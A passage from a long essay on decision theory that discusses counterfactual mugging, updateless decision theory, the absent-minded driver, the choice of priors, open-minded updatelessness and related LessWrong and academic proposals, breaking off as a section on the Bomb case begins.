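This case is harder for defenders of paying than Newcomb's problem with visible boxes or the man in the desert. Most of the people who leave the $1,000 behind are looking at a million dollars, and the man who pays his reward is safely at home. LessWrong's entry on counterfactual mugging calls such problems "all-upside", because following the better policy improves the agent's present situation. In a "mixed-upside" problem, some of the benefit goes to versions of the agent in other branches, and here all of it does. An agent who pays after tails is $100 poorer than one who refuses after tails. By Gauthier's later test, she should refuse, because she would have been better off if she had never adopted a policy of paying.

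### Updateless decision theory

Nesov ended by asking whether giving up the $100 is "an example of winning". Five months later, Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) proposed *updateless decision theory* (UDT), under which it is. A UDT agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility according to its prior probabilities, whatever evidence has since come in.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, sets it out as a procedure with two steps. Before reading any input, the agent considers every function *f* from possible inputs to outputs and calculates

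$$EU(f) = \sum_E M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

where *E* is a complete history of the world, *U*(*E*) is its utility, and *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability of that history if she implements *f*. She picks the function with the highest total. When an input arrives, she looks up what the function prescribes for it and does that, without calculating any more expected utilities.

She therefore uses the evidence to determine which line of the plan to carry out, but never to change the weights. After seeing tails in Nesov's problem, she still gives each side of the coin a weight of one half, and she pays.

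In Dai's original version, the agent chose an output only for the input she had received, rather than choosing the whole function at once. She picked the output that would lead to the best results across all the possible worlds. This can go wrong when the best output for one input depends on her output for another. Suppose she wins a prize only if her policy is to press different buttons after heads and after tails. She can't tell which button to press after heads until she knows which she would press after tails, and vice versa. Choosing a complete policy avoids this problem because she decides both responses together.

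Dai also shows that the theory can reproduce ordinary learning. Someone draws balls one by one, without replacement, from an urn containing five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, an agent states the probability that the ball will be red, and a logarithmic rule scores her forecasts. The best policy, judged by her prior, is to state the proportion of red balls among those remaining, so she says 1/2 at first and 4/9 if the first ball is red. An agent who updates would make the same forecasts. The agreement result guarantees this, because the score for a forecast doesn't depend on what she would have forecast after other draws.

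The measure of success that goes with UDT is a policy's average by the prior, which Demski also used in his reply to MacAskill. Demski thinks this is well defined for a single agent facing a fixed structure of chance events and choices, though not yet for games with several players or for agents who are uncertain about mathematics. (The paper on FDT concentrated on the mathematical cases, which is his explanation for why this standard doesn't appear in it.)

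The prior average is a clear standard, but it can't be a neutral argument for UDT, because UDT is the rule of maximising that average. EDT wins for the same reason when we score acts with conditional probabilities. Someone who thinks that an agent should use everything she knows will reject both UDT and the standard, so the case for paying needs some other support.

### Would she have agreed beforehand?

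LessWrong's entry on the mugging reports general agreement that anyone who can commit before the toss to paying should do so. In one method Nesov describes, the agent signs a contract with a third party under which she forfeits $1,000 if the predictor asks for $100 and she refuses. After tails, paying costs her $100 and refusing costs $1,000, so even a follower of CDT pays. But in Nesov's problem, she first hears about the game after the coin has landed, and people disagree only about that case.

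One commenter on Nesov's post argues for paying by imagining that the coin landed heads. The predictor tells the agent that he would have given her $10,000, but he forecast that she would refuse to pay after tails. She would certainly wish that she were the sort of person who pays. The commenter concludes that if you want to be the sort of person who does something in a certain situation, you had better do it when the situation arises. Another commenter replies that the coin has been tossed, she has lost, and the offer won't come again. Parfit disputed Gauthier's step from wanting a disposition to acting on it, and the mugging doesn't supply any new reason to take that step.

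*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post from July 2026, suggests treating such verdicts as "cooperating with your past self", which it considers separate from decision theory. This makes paying easier to accept, because a person can admit that keeping a promise has lower expected utility than breaking it and still think she has a reason to keep it. But the agent in Nesov's problem made no promise, and her past self had never heard of the predictor. She would be honouring an agreement that she *would* have made, which is much weaker than an actual agreement.

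Another commenter replaces the predictor with a neighbour. A company has two lottery tickets left at $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. You are out when the seller calls, so your friend Bob buys one for you. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. Most people would pay him, and the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But other readers pointed out that you have a continuing friendship with Bob and want him to do the same again. They also doubted that Bob would have withheld the prize if he had expected you not to repay him. We could change the story so that he would have, but the friendship is harder to remove because it may be why people feel they owe him the money.

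Repeating the offer causes a similar problem. According to LessWrong's entry, Yudkowsky has argued that most people say they would pay if the predictor is described as a regular part of the environment that often makes such offers. But then paying now may improve people's later forecasts about you, in which case CDT can favour paying too. Nesov made his offer unique to rule out this effect.

### Does a branch that didn't happen count?

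The simplest reason to refuse is that the heads branch isn't real. To make this objection as strong as possible, Nesov stipulates that the coin lands tails in practically all the worlds of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Otherwise, a reader might think that another version of the agent really does receive the $10,000, since on that interpretation every possible result of a quantum event occurs in some world.

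The argument from averages therefore looks circular. Its premise is that agents who take account of a branch they know didn't happen get more on average, and its conclusion is that the agent should do the same. But the average of $4,950 includes the $10,000 from that branch, so only someone who already accepts the conclusion has any reason to care about that average.

A defender of paying can answer that, unlike the agent, we are thinking about the problem before meeting any such predictor, when both results of the toss are still possible for us. If decision theory is meant to guide what we do later, we should work out which way of deciding is best from our current position, and that is to pay. We also have to include heads in the description, because a stranger asking for $100 with no story about a coin is a different problem. Demski's general principle is that nobody should state a decision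 problem without specifying how agents come to be in it. He calls this the problem's "construction", and he scores agents by how they handle the whole construction.

This removes the circularity, but only by changing who does the averaging. A person who refuses after tails can agree, as nearly everybody does, that it was worth committing herself while both results were open. But she denies that the view from that earlier position binds her now. If the predictor approaches her before she has ever thought about decision theory, she doesn't even have an earlier conclusion to abandon.

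#### A version in which payers always win

Chris Leong and the LessWrong user Cousin_it independently thought of a version that avoids this dispute about averages. The predictor asks the agent for $100 whichever way the coin lands. He then gives her $10,000 if he predicted that she would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay either way | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
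| Pay only after heads | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay only after tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Whatever happens, people who always pay get $9,900 and people who never pay get nothing. We can see that the payers do better without balancing a real loss against an unreal gain. LessWrong's entry reports the claim that this shows that, in general, we should evaluate decisions by considering other possible branches as well as our own.

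The demonstration depends on a link between the agent's two choices. Suppose the coin has landed heads. If we hold fixed what she would have done after tails, refusing leaves her $100 better off (in the heads column, $10,000 against $9,900 if she would have paid after tails, and $0 against −$100 if she wouldn't). The case is a prisoner's dilemma between the agent and the person she would have been if the coin had landed the other way, which is why its inventors call it the *counterfactual prisoner's dilemma*.

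The link between the two choices is plausible, because the side a coin lands on gives nobody a reason to decide differently. But if the choices are linked, an agent can pay without giving any weight to the other branch. A follower of EDT who has seen heads can treat her own payment as a sign that she would also have paid after tails, and therefore that she will receive $10,000. She pays to get money in the branch she is in. In the original mugging, she can't get any such money after tails, however closely her choices are linked.

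We can try to weaken the link by making the two requests different. If the predictor asks for $200 after tails, people who always pay get $9,900 after heads and $9,800 after tails, still much better than nothing. The agent can no longer simply assume that she would do the same in both cases, so she seems to need a policy covering both. But $200 is so little compared with $10,000 that someone who pays $100 would very probably pay $200 too, so most of the evidence remains.

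The symmetric version is therefore a good argument against updating on the evidence and then treating what one would have done on other evidence as fixed. Agents who follow CDT do this and get nothing whichever way the coin lands. The symmetric version is a much weaker argument for giving up $100 when the agent would have benefited only if the coin had landed the other way.

#### A predictor who rewards refusing

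Another of Nesov's commenters invented *No-mega*, a predictor who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay in the counterfactual mugging, and nothing to anyone who would have paid. He makes no offer and asks for nothing. Let *r* be the prior probability that the agent will meet No-mega and not Nesov's predictor. A policy of paying averages $4,950 with Nesov's predictor and $0 with No-mega, while refusing averages $0 and $10,000. Paying is better when

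$$4{,}950\,(1-r) > 10{,}000\,r$$

so *r* must be below about 33%.

This resembles Newcomb's Revenge, but it raises a further problem for UDT. One commenter dismissed No-mega because the problem says that Nesov's predictor has already appeared, so the chance of meeting that predictor is now 1. Another objected that an updateless agent isn't supposed to reason like that. An agent who updates can ignore No-mega once she sees which predictor she has met, but an agent who follows UDT has to keep giving No-mega the weight he had in her prior. Whether she pays therefore depends on how likely each predictor seemed from her starting point, and on how much she already knew then.

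### The absent-minded driver

The two averages can also disagree when no predictor is involved and every branch is real. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a driver in a bar planning her trip home. To get home, which is worth 4, she has to leave the motorway at the second exit. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if she passes both exits, she will have to spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and she knows that when she reaches one, she won't remember whether she has already passed another.

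She can't plan to take the second exit, because any instruction she gives herself applies at both. If she always exits, she gets 0, and if she always continues, she gets 1. She can do better by tossing a coin at each exit, which averages 1.25. More generally, if she continues with probability *p* each time, her average is

$$(1-p)\times 0 + p(1-p)\times 4 + p^2\times 1 = 4p - 3p^2$$

This is highest when *p* is 2/3, with an average of 4/3.

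#### What she calculates at an exit

Now suppose she arrives at an exit. She knew she would, so she learns nothing new, and her preferences haven't changed. However, she may be at either exit. If she follows her plan on many trips, she reaches the first exit every time and the second exit on two trips out of three. Of every five times she is at an exit, three are at the first one, so she gives a probability of 3/5 to being there.

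Let *α* be the probability that she is at the first exit, and suppose that she is choosing a new probability *p* of continuing, which she will also use at the second exit if she gets there. Her expected utility is

$$\alpha\,(4p - 3p^2) + (1-\alpha)(4 - 3p)$$

Her expected utility is highest when *p* = (7*α* − 3)/(6*α*). If *α* is 3/5, the best value of *p* is 1/3. By this calculation, changing the plan raises her expected utility from 1.6 to 1.8.

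But if she makes this change at every exit, her average per trip falls to 4/3 − 3/9 = 1, the same as she would get by always continuing.

Part of the problem is that the probability of 3/5 came from the old plan. A driver who continues only a third of the time reaches the second exit less often, so she should be 75% sure that she is at the first. With that belief, the formula gives a probability of 1/2 for continuing, which changes the right belief again. Her belief and her choice are consistent with each other only when she continues with probability 4/9. According to Piccione and Rubinstein, this is the only time-consistent strategy in the problem, although it isn't the best one.

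Another approach builds the dependence into the formula from the start. If she continues with probability *p*, she should believe that she is at the first exit with probability 1/(1 + *p*). Substituting this gives

$$\frac{8p - 6p^2}{1+p}$$

which is highest at about *p* = 0.53. Commenters on Dai's post *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009) identified the mistake here as double counting. The top of the fraction is exactly twice the average per trip, because trips that pass both exits enter the calculation once at each. The formula therefore gives an average per *exit reached*, but the driver gets only one payoff per *trip*.

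| Chance of continuing | How she arrives at it | Expected utility at an exit | Average per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | The plan from the bar | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| 1/3 | Revising the plan, with *α* fixed at 3/5 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| 4/9 | Revising until belief and choice agree | 1.64 | 1.19 |
| 0.53 | Maximising the average per exit reached | 1.67 | 1.28 |

Every revision looks better than the plan when she is at an exit, and every one of them leaves her worse off per trip.

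The agreement result fails here because the same evidence, "I am at an exit", can occur twice on one trip. The payoff then depends on two applications of the same instruction, so we can't split the policy's average into a separate term for each decision. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) observes that absent-mindedness can change probabilities even when no new information has arrived.

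#### Holding the other exit fixed

In *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry deny that there is any paradox. They agree that the driver has different things to consider at the bar and on the road. But they argue that at an exit she can decide only what to do at that exit, so she should treat her behaviour at the other one as given.

Suppose she expects to follow the plan at the other exit, and therefore gives the first exit a probability of 3/5. Leaving the road now is worth

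$$\tfrac{3}{5}\times 0 + \tfrac{2}{5}\times 4 = \tfrac{8}{5}$$

If she continues from the first exit, she will get home with probability 1/3 and reach the motel with probability 2/3, which averages 2. Continuing is therefore worth

$$\tfrac{3}{5}\times 2 + \tfrac{2}{5}\times 1 = \tfrac{8}{5}$$

The two acts are equally good, so she has no reason to depart from her plan. If she expected to continue less than two thirds of the time, continuing now would be strictly better, and if she expected to continue more often, leaving would be. Since she knows she will reason the same way at both exits, two thirds is the only stable probability.

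Piccione and Rubinstein describe the same method in their original paper and credit discussions with Aumann and the economist Roger Myerson. They prove that the best plan always passes this test. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board finds a counterexample when the situations a player can't tell apart no longer form separate groups. This is the case for a driver who would recognise the first exit but, at the second, wouldn't know which exit she was at.

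The test is better at confirming a good plan than at finding one. Suppose someone presses a left or right button in the morning, forgets which, and has to press one again in the evening. Two lefts win $1, two rights win $2, and one of each wins nothing. If she expects to press left in the evening, left is best in the morning, and if she thinks she pressed left in the morning, left is best in the evening. So pressing left twice passes the test, even though pressing right twice would win more.

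Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, adds that a driver who expects to follow the plan has no positive reason to follow it at this exit. Every choice, including leaving for certain, is worth 8/5 to her. The method also gives no stable answer if she has no coin. If she expects to continue, she should leave, and if she expects to leave, she must be at the first exit and should continue. Yet her best plan is clearly to always continue, which gets her 1, while always leaving gets her 0. Aumann and his colleagues don't find this case very interesting, but Piccione and Rubinstein think the paradox is strongest there.

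In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their reply to critics, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) also question the assumption that the driver's present act is a one-off. She faces identical circumstances at the other exit, so a change of mind now is surely evidence about what she does there. This is the old disagreement about what to hold fixed. An evidential theorist lets the driver's expected behaviour at the other exit vary with her choice at this one, while Aumann, Hart and Perry hold it fixed, as a causal theorist would.

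#### Changing the beliefs instead

Schwarz's own solution lets the driver's choices vary together but changes the probabilities. When she plans to continue two thirds of the time, she has a 1/3 chance of meeting only one exit and a 2/3 chance of meeting two. The earlier calculation counted exits, which gave a probability of 3/5 that she is at the first one. Schwarz starts with the chances of each kind of trip and divides the 2/3 equally between the two exits on the longer trip, so the driver's probability of being at the first exit is 1/3 + 1/3, or 2/3. He also adjusts her probability for the coin toss at the first exit, because being there is some evidence that the trip is a short one. With both changes, the expected utility of continuing with probability *p*, calculated at an exit, is 4*p* − 3*p*², the same as at the bar.

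The result is elegant because it also removes a second oddity. With the earlier probabilities, the driver values her plan at 4/3 in the bar but at 8/5 once she reaches an exit, even though she always knew she would reach one. Piccione and Rubinstein report Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern's observation that she would accept 4/3 as a fair price for the trip while in the bar but refuse it on the road. With Schwarz's probabilities, she values the plan at 4/3 in both places.

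Piccione and Rubinstein had already considered beliefs of this kind, and warned that someone could exploit an agent who holds them. Suppose a fair coin determines whether an agent will face one decision point or two, and that she can't tell the points apart. By Schwarz's method, she thinks there is a 50% chance that there is only one. At each point someone offers her a bet that wins $1.10 if there is only one and loses $1 if there are two. The bet looks good, so she always accepts it. But she loses twice when there are two points, so on average she loses 45 cents. She can avoid this loss if she notices that accepting once means accepting every time, and so counts a loss of $2 when there are two points. That is consistent with how Schwarz's driver treats her choices at the two exits, but it means evaluating the bet as a policy.

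#### Following the plan

A driver who follows UDT uses the prior to work out the best policy, continues with probability 2/3 at each exit, and never needs to ask which exit she has reached. Dai wonders why Aumann and his colleagues didn't simply tell the driver to remember or recalculate her plan. But he admits that UDT is not very satisfying as an account of belief. The driver can sensibly wonder where she is, and would need an answer if someone offered her a bet on it.

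Agreement about what the driver should do is unusually wide. Piccione and Rubinstein say that most of the replies to their paper lead to the original plan, though by different routes, and they think she should obviously commit to it if she can. They remain unsure only how to justify keeping to it at the exit. The driver is therefore a better example than the mugging for someone who wants to judge decisions by the policy's average. She gives up nothing that she can identify as a gain, and the trips on which the plan does well may still be ahead of her.

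For the same reason, the driver's case can't settle the dispute about the mugging. The driver can reason from what she knows on the road and still keep to her plan, either by holding her choice at the other exit fixed or by changing how she divides her beliefs between the exits. But the agent facing Nesov's predictor already knows that the coin landed tails, so no change in her beliefs about where she is will make it worthwhile to pay the $100 in that branch.

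## How much the starting point may be assumed to know

A follower of UDT never replaces her prior, so it affects her choices for life. In the counterfactual mugging, we gave her a prior in which the coin is fair, the predictor exists and nobody else is handing out money. A different prior can reverse her decision, even if she observes exactly the same things.

### Predictors who never appear

The simplest example is No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay the mugger. As we saw, paying is the better policy only if the prior probability of meeting him rather than the mugger is below about 33%. One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagines a box with this probability written on it, from which one of the two predictors will emerge. If the probability is 10%, paying is better, with an average gain of $4,455 compared with $1,000 for refusing. If it is 50%, refusing is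 better, with an average of $5,000 compared with $2,475 for paying. Without a label, the agent has to judge for herself how likely each predictor is, and another commenter sees no reason to expect one more than the other, which would make refusing the better policy.

But we can also add a third predictor, who gives $10,000 to people who *would* pay the mugger. Nesov thinks that such possibilities almost certainly cancel out. They have to cancel quite precisely, though. If the mugger has a probability of *m*, No-mega *r* and the third predictor *r*′, paying is better only when

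$$4{,}950\,m > 10{,}000\,(r - r')$$

So the answer changes if No-mega's probability exceeds the third predictor's by more than about half of *m*. Since *m* is tiny for anyone who has never met such a being, a very slight difference between the probabilities of two other unfamiliar beings is enough.

### A state of knowledge that nobody has held

We could avoid these extra predictors by starting from a state of knowledge that includes the mugger's offer but not the result of the toss. The agent was never in such a state, because she learned about both at the same time.

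| What the starting point includes | Better policy |
|---|---|
| The offer and the result of the toss | Refuse |
| The offer but not the result | Pay |
| Neither | Depends on which other predictors are likely |

Nesov replies that the middle state can be hypothetical. We construct it afterwards by taking what the agent knows now and removing the result of the toss. He admits that UDT gives no special reason to remove only that result, since the theory is meant to set aside everything the agent has learned. He stops there because this leaves a problem we can solve. By the same method, an agent who knows that No-mega is operating should take him into account, and one who doesn't know it should ignore him.

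As Demski notes in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), people usually construct the starting point without saying so. In the story, the coin has landed tails, but they write down a prior that gives heads a probability of one half. This is enough to set a puzzle, but it is incomplete as advice to an agent. She has to update on the offer but not on the coin, so she needs a rule for which facts to update on.

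A fair coin also makes the choice of starting point look easier than it is, because everyone gives heads the same probability at any time before the toss. Suppose instead that the predictor looks at a marble in an urn. If it is red, he gives $1,000 to people who would pay after blue, and if it is blue, he asks for $1,000. Paying is the better policy only if red has a probability above one half. An agent who has studied the urn for years may have thought red was 40% likely when she was young and 70% likely last month. She should refuse according to the earlier estimate but pay according to the later one.

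The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is sympathetic to acting on the policy one would have wanted to adopt, but he doesn't know which standpoint to choose it from. If we go back to before we knew what was in the predictor's boxes, he asks, why not go back to childhood, or to an unborn soul that may not know basic logic? Many people grew up in a religion they now reject, and few would want to be bound by the policy that looked best to them then. We could imagine a much better informed child, but then we have to decide which facts the child knows.

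Carlsmith also doubts that anyone could work out what the ideal policy is, even from an agreed standpoint. For Parfit's man in the desert, perhaps the best policy is to pay the driver once he is home, or perhaps it is to refuse the lift, even a free one, so that his younger self has less reason to go on ill-advised desert trips. These doubts make Carlsmith uncertain about the approach, but he doesn't conclude that we should reject it.

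### Replacing the coin with arithmetic

The starting point also has to include some mathematical knowledge. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov (2009) replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. The predictor tells the agent that the digit is 8, which is even, and asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, he would have given her $10,000, provided she would have paid on an even digit. Someone who has never calculated the digit should treat odd and even as equally likely, so a policy of paying gains $4,950 on average, as it does with the coin.

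Unlike a coin, which could have landed the other way, the digit could not have been odd, so it is harder to say what the predictor is forecasting. Suppose he uses the next digit, which is 5. To decide whether to give her the money, he needs to know what she would do if it were even. He can't just run her reasoning, because she would calculate the digit and get 5. Nesov's predictor therefore replaces the result of that one calculation with "even" and runs the rest of her reasoning.

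A commenter asks what the predictor would do with the statement that 0 is odd. This would be much harder, because people use facts like that throughout their thinking, so the predictor has no single calculation to alter. The commenter concludes that "what you would do if 1 were even" has no objective answer, because the result depends on how the predictor chooses to make the change. What she would do if somebody *told* her that the digit was even does have an objective answer, since the predictor can give that message to its model of her and see how the model responds. But a comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) points out that this no longer helps if she checks the digit herself, because when the digit is odd, the check would expose the lie.

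#### Knowing all of mathematics, or none

If the starting point includes all of mathematics, the agent has always assigned probability 1 to the 10,000th digit of pi being even. Paying then costs her $100 for certain, so she refuses. She still pays when the predictor tosses a coin. She also pays if he picked the position of the digit at random, because about half the digits of pi are odd and she can't work out from mathematics which position he would pick.

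If the starting point includes no mathematics at all, she pays even when the fact in question is as obvious as whether 2 + 2 is even. But she also can't begin to work out what to do, because averaging payoffs takes arithmetic, and working out what a predictor will calculate takes much more.

So the starting point needs to include some mathematics but not all of it. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues that consistency then requires an agent to keep her original ignorance. A machine that can't calculate the millionth digit of pi has to write a program that will face the mugger in its place. The program will be able to calculate anything, and the machine will keep the winnings. The machine decides only whether the program pays, which amounts to a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. This is a good bet, so the machine writes a program that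 pays. The program later finds that the digit is even, as easily as we find that 2 + 2 = 4, and pays anyway. An agent who is in both positions at different times also has to keep paying once she can calculate the digit.

Participants at a 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, discussed a theory along these lines. According to *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, an agent should act on a "logical prior" inherited from creators who were too weak to do the calculation. The agent should pay in the mugging, but if offered an ordinary bet on the digit, it should calculate the digit and bet accordingly.

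This is consistent because, in an ordinary bet, what the agent wins if the digit is even doesn't depend on what she would have done if it were odd. Calculating first is therefore the best policy even by the ignorant prior, just as it was best to feel the texture of the ball before betting on its colour. But the choice of creators seems arbitrary, since two equally capable agents who know all the same facts would treat the mugger differently if only one of them had creators who could calculate the digit.

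A reviewer of Demski's essay instead argues that an agent should keep her prior about the physical world but learn from experience about mathematics. She would continue paying when the outcome depends on a coin flip, but eventually stop paying when it depends on a digit of pi. This avoids sacrifices for the sake of impossible worlds, but leaves her tied to her original opinions about everything except mathematics.

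### When the starting point is bad

Those opinions may be poor. Demski imagines an agent whose prior gives a 50% chance that she will live in *Lizard World* instead of on Earth. The lizards reward anyone whose policy is to behave as an updating agent would, which includes refusing counterfactual muggings on Earth. She turns out to live on Earth, where no lizards exist to reward her. If she follows UDT and the reward in Lizard World is large enough, she still refuses every mugging on Earth for the rest of her life.

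The 50% isn't essential. Suppose that Lizard World has a prior probability of one in a million and that each extra dollar is worth the same to her however much she has. A reward of $5 billion is then enough to outweigh a gain of $4,950 on Earth. Agents who have to learn what world they are in need a broad prior, which gives some probability to many strange worlds.

Martín Soto criticised UDT in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent need not stay ignorant. Soto agreed that the agent ignores new information only when her prior makes using it look harmful, for example because other agents could exploit her responses. In Lizard World, the agent's prior makes responding properly to the mugger look harmful, and no later experience can correct this mistake.

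Even a sensible prior can lead to strange behaviour. In another of Demski's cases, the mugger comes back every week and says he is using the original coin toss. Had it landed heads, he would have given the agent $10,000 every week. Judged by the prior, each payment is as good a bet as the first, so she pays $100 a week for ever. Demski expects that many people who would pay the first time would feel foolish by the hundredth week, when they would have paid $10,000 in total. The calculation is the same every week, so anyone who thinks the agent should stop has to explain why the possibility of heads should count for less than it did at first.

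### Revising the prior without updating on everything

*Open-minded updatelessness* is a family of proposals for correcting a prior while keeping some of the benefits of a fixed policy. LessWrong's entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026, describes the aim as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on the evidence. The proposals differ on which changes to allow.

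#### Possibilities the agent had never considered

Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), allow an agent to revise her prior when she thinks of a possibility it left out. She asks what probability she should have given that possibility at the outset, then follows the best policy by the revised prior. She doesn't update on what has happened since. An agent who had never thought of No-mega could therefore add him to her prior, but she would still give heads a probability of one half.

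They illustrate this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. Alice's opponent predicts how she will respond, chooses his own move, and lets her see it before she makes hers. A normal opponent swerves if he predicts that she would keep going whatever he did, while a crazy one always keeps going.

| Alice's policy | Normal opponent | Crazy opponent |
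|---|---|---|
| Always keep going | 0 | −10 |
| Swerve if he keeps going | −1 | −1 |

If Alice always keeps going, she averages −10*c*, where *c* is the prior probability that her opponent is crazy. Swerving averages −1, so she should always keep going only if *c* is below 1/10. Suppose she has never heard of crazy opponents and decides always to keep going. She then sees her opponent keep going and realises that he might be crazy. If she sticks to her policy, she risks a crash that she didn't consider when she chose it. If she is open-minded and decides that *c* should have been 1/2 all along, keeping going averages −5, so she swerves.

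A normal opponent can exploit this. He knows that if he keeps going, Alice will think of crazy opponents and swerve, so he keeps going. Macé and colleagues show that in some problems an agent can't both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the policy that is best by her revised prior. They prefer to follow the revised prior. When a reader objected that revoking a commitment gives up value, they answered that it gives up no *expected* value by the probabilities that Alice now thinks she should have started with. This seems right if her new probabilities are better, but it is less reassuring when her opponent has chosen what she thinks about.

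#### Letting old facts count

Adding possibilities doesn't get rid of Lizard World, which was in the prior from the beginning. Demski therefore considers a rule called *Eventual Learning*. At any time, the agent follows UDT with the prior she would have had after updating on everything up to some earlier date, and that date keeps moving forward.

If the delay is one year, she pays the mugger for any coin he tossed within the last year. She always pays if he returns every week with a new coin, which is what Demski wants, but she stops after a year if he keeps using the old one. She also stops worrying about lizards once she has known for a year that she lives on Earth.

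The rule's drawback is that, before the first toss, she would have preferred a policy of paying every week for ever, because a predictor who knows that she will stop after a year would give her $10,000 a week for only a year after heads. Any agent who updates, even slowly, can therefore have a reason to change herself into one who doesn't. Demski raises this objection himself, and answers that it assumes the prior was good. If the prior was bad, what looks like a good reason according to it may not be a reason at all. He doesn't fully endorse Eventual Learning, and uses it mainly to show that following UDT can conflict with learning.

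He also said in 2024 that he knew of no proof that UDT itself would avoid this kind of instability. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch such a proof. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that payoffs depend only on outward behaviour. Every policy that includes changing oneself then has the same expected utility as another policy that produces the same behaviour without the change. So an agent who chooses a whole policy by UDT never strictly prefers one that involves changing herself.

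Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes a single choice at the start and never has to trust a later self whose reasoning she can't predict. The result also doesn't help with bad priors, because the agent judges possible changes by the prior she already has. An agent who fears the lizards will therefore approve of continuing to fear them.

#### Bargaining between hypotheses

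Another approach limits how much the agent can be required to give up in one branch for the sake of another. In an example from Demski's essay, the mugger will come five times and the agent has $500. How often she should pay is treated as a bargain between the branch that benefits and the branch that pays. The solution is the number of payments that gives the largest *product* of her final wealth in the two branches.

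| Times she pays | Wealth in the branch that benefits | Wealth in the branch that pays | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

She pays twice and then stops. An agent who maximises her average wealth by the prior would pay all five times.

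Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) turns this idea into a definite proposal. Its main example is a machine that has to act on what people value, which is equally likely to be rainbows or puppies. The machine will soon find out which. A world full of rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and a world full of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. But people may also care about what the machine would have made if they had held the other value.

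| Policy | Average if people care only about the actual world | Average if they care equally about both |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make whatever people value | 95 | 95 |

In the right-hand column, the best policy by the prior is to make rainbows even after discovering that people want puppies. Demski's bargaining solution requires a policy to score at least as well under each hypothesis as an updating agent would, which here means an agent that makes whatever people value. It then picks the policy with the largest product of gains above that level. Always making rainbows would score 0 instead of 90 under the puppy hypothesis, so the solution rules it out, and the machine makes whatever people value.

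One reader objected that if people care equally about both worlds, making rainbows everywhere is correct, because rainbows are easier to make. Demski replied that this would be true if the equal odds were part of what people value. He means the odds to express ignorance about people's true values, and a policy that ignores those values could be a catastrophe that the machine had enough information to avoid. To get a guarantee under each hypothesis, he accepts an average of 95 by the prior when 100 was available, and so gives up the original standard.

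Demski admits that the proposal also has a technical flaw. If two hypotheses rank policies in exactly opposite orders, no policy can produce a gain under both. The product of gains is then zero for every policy that produces a loss under neither, so the method can't choose among those policies. A sufficiently broad prior contains an opposite for every hypothesis, so the flaw affects the kind of agent Demski wants to help.

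### Updating after all

These difficulties strengthen the case for using all of one's evidence. An agent who updates can ignore No-mega when she meets the mugger, and can ignore Lizard World once she has good evidence that she is on Earth. She doesn't need to construct a state of knowledge she never had. She also starts from a prior, but its influence usually fades. Two people who begin with different opinions about a coin's bias will nearly agree after a thousand tosses, provided neither had ruled out the truth. But two followers of UDT with the same evidence may disagree forever, because they still weight the branches as they did at the start.

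But updating doesn't cure every bad prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) studies AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that updates on everything it observes and maximises expected reward. For any policy that a computer could carry out, the paper constructs a "dogmatic prior" that gives a high probability to a world in which any departure from that policy leads to zero reward for ever. AIXI then follows the policy unless it expects very little reward from doing so. While it does, everything it sees is equally likely whether or not it is in that world, so its belief that it is never weakens. A bad prior can therefore keep an agent from having the experience that would correct it.

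An agent who updates may even have a reason to pay the mugger. Suppose he makes his forecast by simulating her so accurately that the simulation can't tell itself apart from her, and he does this only when the coin lands heads. Someone who hears that it landed tails may then be the real agent after tails or the simulation after heads. If she gives each possibility a probability of one half and cares about the real agent's money, the causal effects of paying are worth

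$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 10{,}000 - \tfrac{1}{2}\times 100 = 4{,}950$$

This is the average that UDT gets from the prior, and she reached it without giving any weight to a branch she knows didn't happen. However, the argument works only if the predictor simulates her in detail. It gives her no reason to pay a predictor who is simply a good judge of character.

The method can also fail when the predictor does use simulations. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes a choice between two boxes in which the best policy by the prior is to take neither. If the agent is the simulation, she either prefers the box she was less likely to choose or has no preference. If she is real, she would rather take a box than leave both. So as long as she thinks she might be real, she takes one, whatever she believes about her own likely choice. If she can't randomise,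 no such belief will lead her to the best policy.

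## Acting in the unlucky branch: the Bomb case

An agent who pays in the counterfactual mugging loses $100 in her unlucky branch. If a policy's prior average is the right standard, it should still apply when the loss in that branch is far larger. MacAskill designed a case in which the agent loses her life in the unlucky branch.

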